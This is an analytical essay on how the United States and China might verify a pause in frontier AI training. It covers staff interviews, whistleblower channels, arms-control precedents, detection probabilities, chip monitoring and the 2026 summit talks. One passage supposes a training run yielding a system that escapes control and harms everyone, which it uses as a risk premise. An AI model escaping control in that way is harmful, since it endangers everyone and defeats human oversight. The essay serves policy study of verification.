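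The arrangement that Baker and colleagues designed for reading declarations suggests a compromise. An official could approve the questions beforehand and check that nobody carries out documents, but wait out of earshot during the answers. The verifier could then ask ten engineers separately what the cluster was doing in the second week of October. The host could coach them, but they would have to remember the same story in some detail, or all claim to have forgotten. Lie detectors are unlikely to show who is telling the truth. Scher includes polygraphs in the catalogue but notes that scientists haven't established their reliability for screening, and Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing better lie detectors, because governments could abuse them.

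Scher also proposes that world leaders publicly declare secret work on frontier AI a serious offence, even if a superior ordered it, and encourage staff to report it. The precedent is a May 1973 order from CIA director James Schlesinger, who told all employees to report any activity that might fall outside the agency's legal powers. The replies filled about 700 pages. The New York Times made some of these activities public in December 1974.

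Schlesinger had been CIA director for only three months when he ordered staff to report any activities outside the agency's charter, because he wanted to know what his predecessors had allowed. A Chinese leader who wanted to keep the pause could use a similar order to expose a company, or a ministry acting alone. The order would make it harder for a manager to convince an engineer that a training run was an authorised exception. If the leader had personally approved the run, a private message to the 20 people involved would cancel the public order. They would then know that the leader had lied, which might trouble one of them. Scher doesn't count the measure as verification in the usual sense.

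### Why a host might accept visits

Interview rights would be reciprocal, so if Americans could question DeepSeek's staff in Hangzhou, Chinese officials could question OpenAI's in San Francisco. Each government would worry that the other was using the interviews to recruit spies or steal designs, so both would have reason to keep the questions narrow. It might be enough to ask employees whether the declaration about their work is accurate, whether they know of any training above the limit, and whether anyone is missing from the staff list. Honest answers would reveal almost nothing about how a model works, and employees could complain if an interviewer asked for more.

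Harack and colleagues describe an even narrower version in which each person gives a single yes or no, and both governments learn only the total. This protects trade secrets very well, but inspectors couldn't tell from a total of one where to go. And if one honest employee in 1,000 answered yes by mistake, a round of 300 employees would produce at least one false alarm 26% of the time. The total might still be useful for deciding when to hold fuller interviews.

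The agreement must also deter states from refusing. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier could presume that an uncooperative state is hiding a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or that the agreement could treat refusal itself as a violation. The presumption is fairer if the questions are narrow, because an honest government then has less reason to refuse. The agreement also needs a rule for absences. Illness could explain why nine of the 300 employees missed a visit, but if the same nine missed three rounds and all worked on one team, the verifier should insist on seeing them.

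Beijing might even want the visits, because they could reveal that a Chinese company was deceiving it. It would then have strong reason to make staff attend and to punish managers who coached them. If Beijing later cheated on the pause itself, it would want the visits much less, but withdrawing from them by then would attract attention.

### Whether the visits could expose a state secret

Researchers disagree about how well these measures would work against a determined government. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective and stress that they have strong precedents. Baker and colleagues think a full programme could in principle verify compliance on its own, but call its effectiveness unclear because it depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. Harack and colleagues, the most pessimistic, conclude that whistleblower schemes can be useful in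 relatively open fields, such as academic research in open societies, but not for checking militaries or secret government projects.

Their main reason is that a government has too many ways to influence its own people. It can hide the work from everyone on the list, choose loyal staff or threaten employees' relatives. An honest government can't prove it has done none of these things. Even if it handed over all its personnel rules, the verifier wouldn't know whether a security officer had privately threatened an engineer.

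This is convincing for a small project inside the armed forces, but less so if a government wants to train one of the world's strongest models quickly, because the people who can do that are scarce and mostly work for well-known companies. David Luan, who ran an Amazon AI laboratory, estimated in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge amount of computing power to develop a frontier model. If China used its best-known engineers, they would have to attend the visits or their absence would be noticeable. If it used an unknown team, it would probably get a weaker model, or get it later. So the visits could make cheating harder even if nobody ever reported anything, at least until AI systems can replace the famous engineers.

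## What unequal employee evidence means for mutual restraint

If the United States and China promised each other the same training pause, the United States would take the bigger risk, because staff at American developers might well expose an American breach, while a Chinese breach would probably stay hidden. The United States might reasonably refuse to give up training in return for a promise it could hardly check.

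In the earlier illustration, staff reports reveal 70% of breaches in the open state and 5% in the closed one, and each government thinks there is a 20% chance that the other will cheat. Let V be what a government gains from a pause that both sides keep, and D what it loses if the other side cheats undetected. Assume that catching the other side ends the pause and leaves the government no better or worse off than before. Signing is then worthwhile only if 0.8V is greater than 0.2 × (1 − p) × D, where p is the chance of catching the other side if it cheats.

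When China watches the United States, p is 0.7, so China can accept a D of up to about 13 times V. When the United States watches China, p is 0.05, so the United States should refuse if D exceeds about 4 times V. If both governments think D is eight times V, China signs and the United States doesn't. The real gap could be wider, because a government that expects to get away with cheating is more likely to try.

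A government that intends to keep the pause loses little if its own breaches would leak, apart from having to deal with false reports. But it can fairly complain that it can't see the other side's breaches. American openness benefits China, so Washington could ask for something in return, such as monitoring devices in Chinese data centres. Chinese officials may not value that openness much, however. They know that PRISM ran for six years before anyone exposed it, and they could suspect that a classified American training project would stay secret as long.

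### Open and closed societies in the Cold War

American and Soviet negotiators argued about the same imbalance for decades. In July 1955 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the two countries exchange plans of their military bases and photograph each other's territory from the air. Soviet analysts could already learn much from American newspapers, maps and budget hearings, so Americans saw this "Open Skies" plan as correcting the imbalance. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev called it espionage. The Soviet Union had fewer bombers and missiles than Americans feared, and secrecy hid both that weakness and the sites an enemy might attack. The same inspection rule was therefore a bigger concession for the Soviet Union, which had more left to reveal.

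Verifying a nuclear test ban would sometimes have required inspectors to visit a site, because seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that during the talks in early 1963, Khrushchev offered three visits a year and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt each government would accept, rather than findings from seismology. The visits would also have created an opportunity for spying. The treaty the two sides signed that summer left underground tests legal.

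Some researchers hoped that citizens could expose violations that inspectors could not find. *Inspection for Disarmament*, a 1958 study edited by Seymour Melman, an industrial engineer at Columbia University, discussed "inspection by the people", under which everyone would have a duty to report secret weapons work to an international body. A poll in the book found the idea popular in several countries, none of them communist. Foreigners could have checked whether Moscow had announced such a duty, but not whether the police had told people to ignore it.

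The physicist Joseph Rotblat revived the idea in the early 1990s. He had left the Manhattan Project in 1944 after learning that Germany was not building a bomb. He wanted a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons to require every member to pass a law making it citizens' right and duty to report violations to an international authority. He was counting especially on scientists and engineers, who would be among the first to notice violations. Article X of the draft by Scher and colleagues, which protects people who report covert training, closely resembles his proposal.

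Rotblat also campaigned for Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who gave a British newspaper photographs of Israel's secret nuclear plant in 1986. Israeli agents abducted Vanunu in Italy, and a court sentenced him to 18 years in prison. He did not expose a treaty breach, because Israel had not joined a treaty against nuclear weapons. But Israel's free elections and lively press did not protect him.

Satellites did more than citizens to reduce the imbalance. From 1960, American satellites photographed Soviet territory without Soviet permission. In 1972 the two countries agreed to limit some of their nuclear forces, and each promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means of verification, such as satellites, or to hide weapons from them. The limits applied to missile silos and submarine launch tubes, which satellites could count, but not to the warheads inside the missiles.

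The Soviet Union accepted serious on-site inspection only in the late 1980s. The United States had demanded visits to suspicious sites "anywhere, anytime", but it retreated in 1987 when it became likely that Soviet inspectors would get the same right on American soil. Even so, the START I treaty of 1991 led to hundreds of inspection visits in its first few years, as Scher and colleagues note.

### China and human intelligence in the test ban talks

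China argued that information from spies should never justify an inspection under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which negotiators drafted in Geneva between 1994 and 1996. The treaty provides for inspections at the site of a suspected explosion, and delegations disagreed about what evidence should justify one. The United States wanted to be able to use what its own monitoring had found. China objected that this would favour the countries with the best satellites.

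Article IV of the treaty was a compromise. A government may base a request for an inspection on data from the treaty's own network of sensors, on "relevant technical information" from national technical means, or on both. The word "technical" excludes informants. The government must also have obtained the information from national technical means in line with international law, including respect for sovereignty. At least 30 of the 51 members of the Executive Council must approve the inspection. When China signed the treaty in September 1996, it declared that it firmly opposed any abuse of verification rights to infringe its sovereignty, including the use of espionage or human intelligence.

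The treaty has never taken effect, because China, the United States and others have not ratified it, but it is the best guide to what Beijing might accept in an AI agreement. If an AI agreement copied this clause, an engineer's report from Hangzhou could not by itself justify inspecting a data centre. The verifier could use the report to decide where to point a satellite, but would need a photograph or a power reading to request a visit. At a small site with nothing unusual to photograph, the report could not lead to an inspection, though the verifier could still ask China for an explanation. The test ban treaty gives a government 48 hours to answer such a request and doesn't limit what may prompt it.

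China has also accepted looser rules. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which it joined in 1997, a government that requests a challenge inspection must explain its concern, but the treaty doesn't exclude evidence from human sources. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it. Members have avoided requesting these inspections, so Beijing's willingness to admit inspectors on an informant's word remains untested. Its acceptance of the treaty would still make it hard for Chinese negotiators to object that the idea is new.

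### When a reporting channel looks like spying

Chinese officials don't seem to have publicly objected to foreign reporting channels for AI staff, but they could easily object that a foreign government was inviting Chinese citizens to pass on secrets about a strategic industry, perhaps for money or a visa. Chinese law would probably treat the exchange as espionage. American officials would react in much the same way if Beijing advertised a confidential reporting line to OpenAI's engineers.

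The objection is much weaker if both governments have agreed on the channel and the questions. Baker and colleagues think governments may see a formal whistleblower programme as legitimate, unlike espionage, and so may let employees talk privately to a verifier.

That would help only with channels China had consented to. An engineer in Hangzhou who no longer trusted the agreed channel and wrote to Washington would recreate the situation Beijing objected to in 1996. Article X would protect such a report, but Chinese negotiators would probably resist that protection more than they would resist any interview, because the state would have no part in the communication.

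### Should technical checks come first?

Many people who write about AI agreements think no government should restrain itself until it can verify that the other is restrained too. Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. Wagman proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that wouldn't depend on trust.

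Dong (2026), a Chinese scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, comes to a similar conclusion. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* calls it a mistake to wait for trust before cooperating, since Cold War arms control didn't. Dong accepts that an open safety pledge without outside verification gives Washington little reassurance, while Beijing can't separate an evaluation system built around American companies' closed models from those companies' interests. Dong proposes jointly designed technical checks, such as records that show whether anyone has altered them and cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing about the model itself. None of Dong's examples involves asking staff.

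*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) is more doubtful about the technology. It points out that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements, which trained experts can check independently, and argues that nothing comparable can detect harmful behaviour by an AI system in advance. This matters less for a pause than for most AI agreements, because a limit on training concerns chips, electricity and time, which are physical quantities.

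The main problem with waiting for technical checks is that they aren't ready. Harack (2026) thinks in *AI Verification* a robust system would take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking. Anyone who insists on strong technical checks before a pause is in practice arguing against a pause in the next few years. Someone who expects dangerous systems sooner than that has a reason to accept weaker evidence.

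### What employees and spies could add

Employee evidence is available now and can help even in China. Baker and colleagues value it partly because it makes technical checks harder to defeat. To sabotage a monitoring feature built into chips, a state might have to slip an altered design into a factory. An interviewee who had worked in hardware manufacturing told them that many people would normally know about such a change, because it needs several layers of approval and leaves a paper trail. Those people work for a chip manufacturer and may have no loyalty to the secret project. This is a good argument for including staff in a system of checks, but a 5% chance of a report is still small.

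Governments could also rely on their own intelligence agencies, which can recruit people, intercept messages and break into computers without permission. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies. Baker and colleagues suggest that smaller countries could depend on the United States and China, which have strong reasons to watch each other. They would not give an international body the power to spy, because that would expose every member to a new risk.

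Unlike a public leak, intelligence may leave a government sure of what it knows but unable to prove it, because publishing an intercepted message would show the other side which line to stop using. Other countries remember the false American claims about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction, and may want more than an American official's word.

The imbalance also applies to human spies. Between 2010 and 2012 the Chinese authorities killed or imprisoned around 20 of the CIA's sources, according to a 2017 report in The New York Times. Intelligence agencies can therefore make up for missing employee reports in China mainly through hacking and interception. Those methods would work best against a project that used the internet or foreign equipment, and a careful government would avoid both.

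### Restraint without checking the rival

A government might also stop or slow down without knowing what its rival is doing. The argument for this depends on where the danger comes from. If each country's next big training run had a 5% chance, independent of the other's, of producing a system that escapes control and harms everyone, the chance of at least one disaster would be nearly 10% with both runs and 5% with only one. A country that stopped would therefore almost halve the risk to its own people, even if its rival cheated.

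But it has also let the rival get ahead. Baker and colleagues warn that one-sided compliance could leave a country at a disadvantage and do little to reduce the danger. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) likewise concludes from game theory that a one-sided slowdown would fail. With the figures above, however, the danger does fall. Whether that is worth falling behind depends on how much a government fears its own AI compared with the other side's, and American officials have so far seemed to fear China's more.

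In November 1969 President Richard Nixon gave up the American biological weapons programme without any way to check the Soviet one, and the Soviet Union then built the largest ever. The United States lost fairly little by stopping, because it had nuclear weapons and its military saw limited use for biological ones. Governments expect powerful AI to be extremely useful, so this precedent applies poorly to AI. It supports modest steps, such as a company's delay of a few weeks, much better than an open-ended halt.

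### Each check exposes more secrets

Daley explains why more monitoring of the closed state, the obvious remedy for unequal evidence, can backfire. The same cluster of chips may train a commercial model, analyse intelligence and run military programmes. To check that a training run has stayed below a limit, a monitor might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. The answers also reveal how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which buildings are used for national security work.

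Better analysis lets a rival learn more from the same reports. An AI system could combine regular reports of total chip use, which look harmless on their own, with satellite pictures, job advertisements and published papers to work out when a laboratory runs its main experiments. A government also has to consider what a rival could learn in a few years by using stronger AI on stored reports.

Daley describes the result as a loop. A government that fears spying hands over less data, which leaves the other side less sure that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which expose more information and increase the fear of spying. Some of the demands will reflect real gaps, and others will come from people who want no agreement and present their opposition as a technical concern.

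The loop can also start in an open society. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared for their trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The same paper predicts that worries about Chinese espionage will make an international AI agency without China more likely than one that includes it. An agency without China would be of little use for a mutual pause.

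Cryptography may weaken the loop. Harack and colleagues, a team at Oxford, describe a scheme in which a developer's chips produce a code for each piece of work, similar to the hash that would protect declarations during staff visits. The developer later brings the data to a neutral data centre that both governments guard. Computers there use the codes to confirm that the data are the original ones, run a test both sides have approved, and release only the result. The team proposed building such a centre alongside special-purpose monitoring hardware in ordinary data centres.

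Part of this already works. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and OpenMined, a non-profit, have run inspected code on private data from several organisations without any organisation revealing its data to the others. They used commercial security features, but Harack would not rely on them to withstand a serious attack by the United States or China.

Employees are the hardest source to limit in this way. Both sides can read a program's code and confirm that it stores nothing it shouldn't, as Harack points out, but nobody can inspect what a person will remember. An engineer who meets a verifier could reveal anything else they know about the company, so China would have to trust the verifier to ask only the agreed questions. Employee interviews therefore need far less new technology than chip monitoring but more goodwill.

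### Ways to narrow the gap

Each side needs enough evidence about the other to make signing worthwhile, but the evidence doesn't have to be equally good on both sides. In the earlier example, where D was eight times V, the United States would need at least a 50% chance of detecting a Chinese breach. As with the 50% deterrence threshold, methods other than staff reports would have to provide about a 47% chance. Both governments could then sign, even though China would still detect American breaches more easily.

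An agreement could therefore give both countries the same rights to inspect data centres, interview staff and monitor chips, and let each rely on the ones it finds most useful. China would learn most from American staff and newspapers, and the United States from Chinese chips and electricity meters. Identical rules would also be easier to defend at home, because neither government would have to admit that it is less trustworthy. The burden would still be unequal, since each side would press hardest for the checks it needed most.

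| Remedy | How it helps the side with less evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Identical rules, different reliance | Makes up for silent staff with other methods | The closed state gives up more secrets |
| Monitoring of chips and data centres | Works even if nobody dares to speak | Not ready, and misses small or hidden sites |
| Short pauses that both sides must renew | Limits how far a cheat can get ahead | A short training run may fit inside one pause |
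| A limit well below the dangerous level | Makes small undetected breaches harmless | Better methods lower the dangerous level over time |
| Advance notice of training instead of a pause | Requires less trust | Lets dangerous training continue |

Chip monitoring would do most to make up for missing employee evidence, but it would be a large industrial project. Baker and colleagues estimate that precise checks may need a sensor or a device reading network traffic for every AI chip in a data centre, which would mean making and installing millions of them. Fewer would be enough if governments could accept larger errors. Scher and colleagues propose first moving nearly all AI chips into declared sites. They expect this to be easy to verify for large data centres, because intelligence agencies probably already know where those are. Each government would collect the chips from smaller ones under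 international oversight, so this step again depends on that government's honesty.

A six-month pause that ends unless both sides renew it would reduce D, the loss from undetected cheating, because a violator could get at most a few months ahead before the other side could leave. A government left only 56% sure by an engineer's worrying but unproven report could decline to renew without accusing anyone. However, suspicion alone could also end a pause that both sides were keeping. Companies might spend the six months buying chips and preparing to start training the day the pause lapsed.

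The level of the limit also matters. In 1988 Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, defended a missile treaty by arguing that verification was effective if it could catch a militarily significant violation in time to respond, even if it missed smaller ones. By that standard, it would make sense to set the limit on AI training well below the point of danger. If training became dangerous at around 10²⁶ FLOP and the limit was 10²⁴, a violator could exceed the limit tenfold without much harm. To reach 10²⁶ in three months, it would need about 32,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed. At a single site these would use over 30 megawatts, and satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about ten.

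Nobody knows where the dangerous level is, though, and it falls as researchers find more efficient ways to train. A violator could also spread the chips over several sites. Daley adds that some models gain abilities by doing more computation when they answer questions, without a new training run. The margin would need regular review, and a cautious government would want to lower the limit at each review.

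Daley's example is a weaker agreement in which both countries keep training but announce every run above a threshold and let the other side monitor it. Governments might accept this more readily than a pause because neither country would have to give up a lead. Employee reports would also be simpler, since an engineer would need to show only that an undeclared run existed. But Daley notes that a country expecting a large and lasting advantage from being first would have little reason to join.

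### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The two governments announced an AI safety dialogue in May 2026, but they are still a long way from any of this. Kimmel wrote in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that earlier talks had turned into exchanges of grievances and that trust remained low on both sides. According to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, the only previous round of official AI talks, in Geneva in 2024, achieved little, and foreign ministry officials rather than technical experts led the Chinese delegation.

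Xi Jinping visited Washington from September 23 to 25. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results, one of which concerns AI. The two sides agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, hold the next exchange in November, and open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. The White House used nearly the same words but called the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. Neither government's wording on AI mentions employees, verification, inspections or limits on training.

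CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups. A week later Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

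Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it. It also reported that Washington had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how this will work. The military agreement would be harder to check than a training pause, because no satellite or chip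 monitor can show whether an officer considered a decision or just pressed a button.

The incident channel could be modestly useful if the two countries ever agreed on a pause. A government that received an engineer's report could use the channel to ask the other about a training run quickly and privately, much as the test ban treaty lets members ask one another for explanations. The published wording does not oblige the other side to answer or to let anyone check the answer.

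Researchers from both countries have gone further than their governments. On November 24, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western authors, set out three approaches that could work together, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. They want the two countries to develop verification tools both can trust, and accept that practical arrangements will need more research, testing and discussion with officials and companies.
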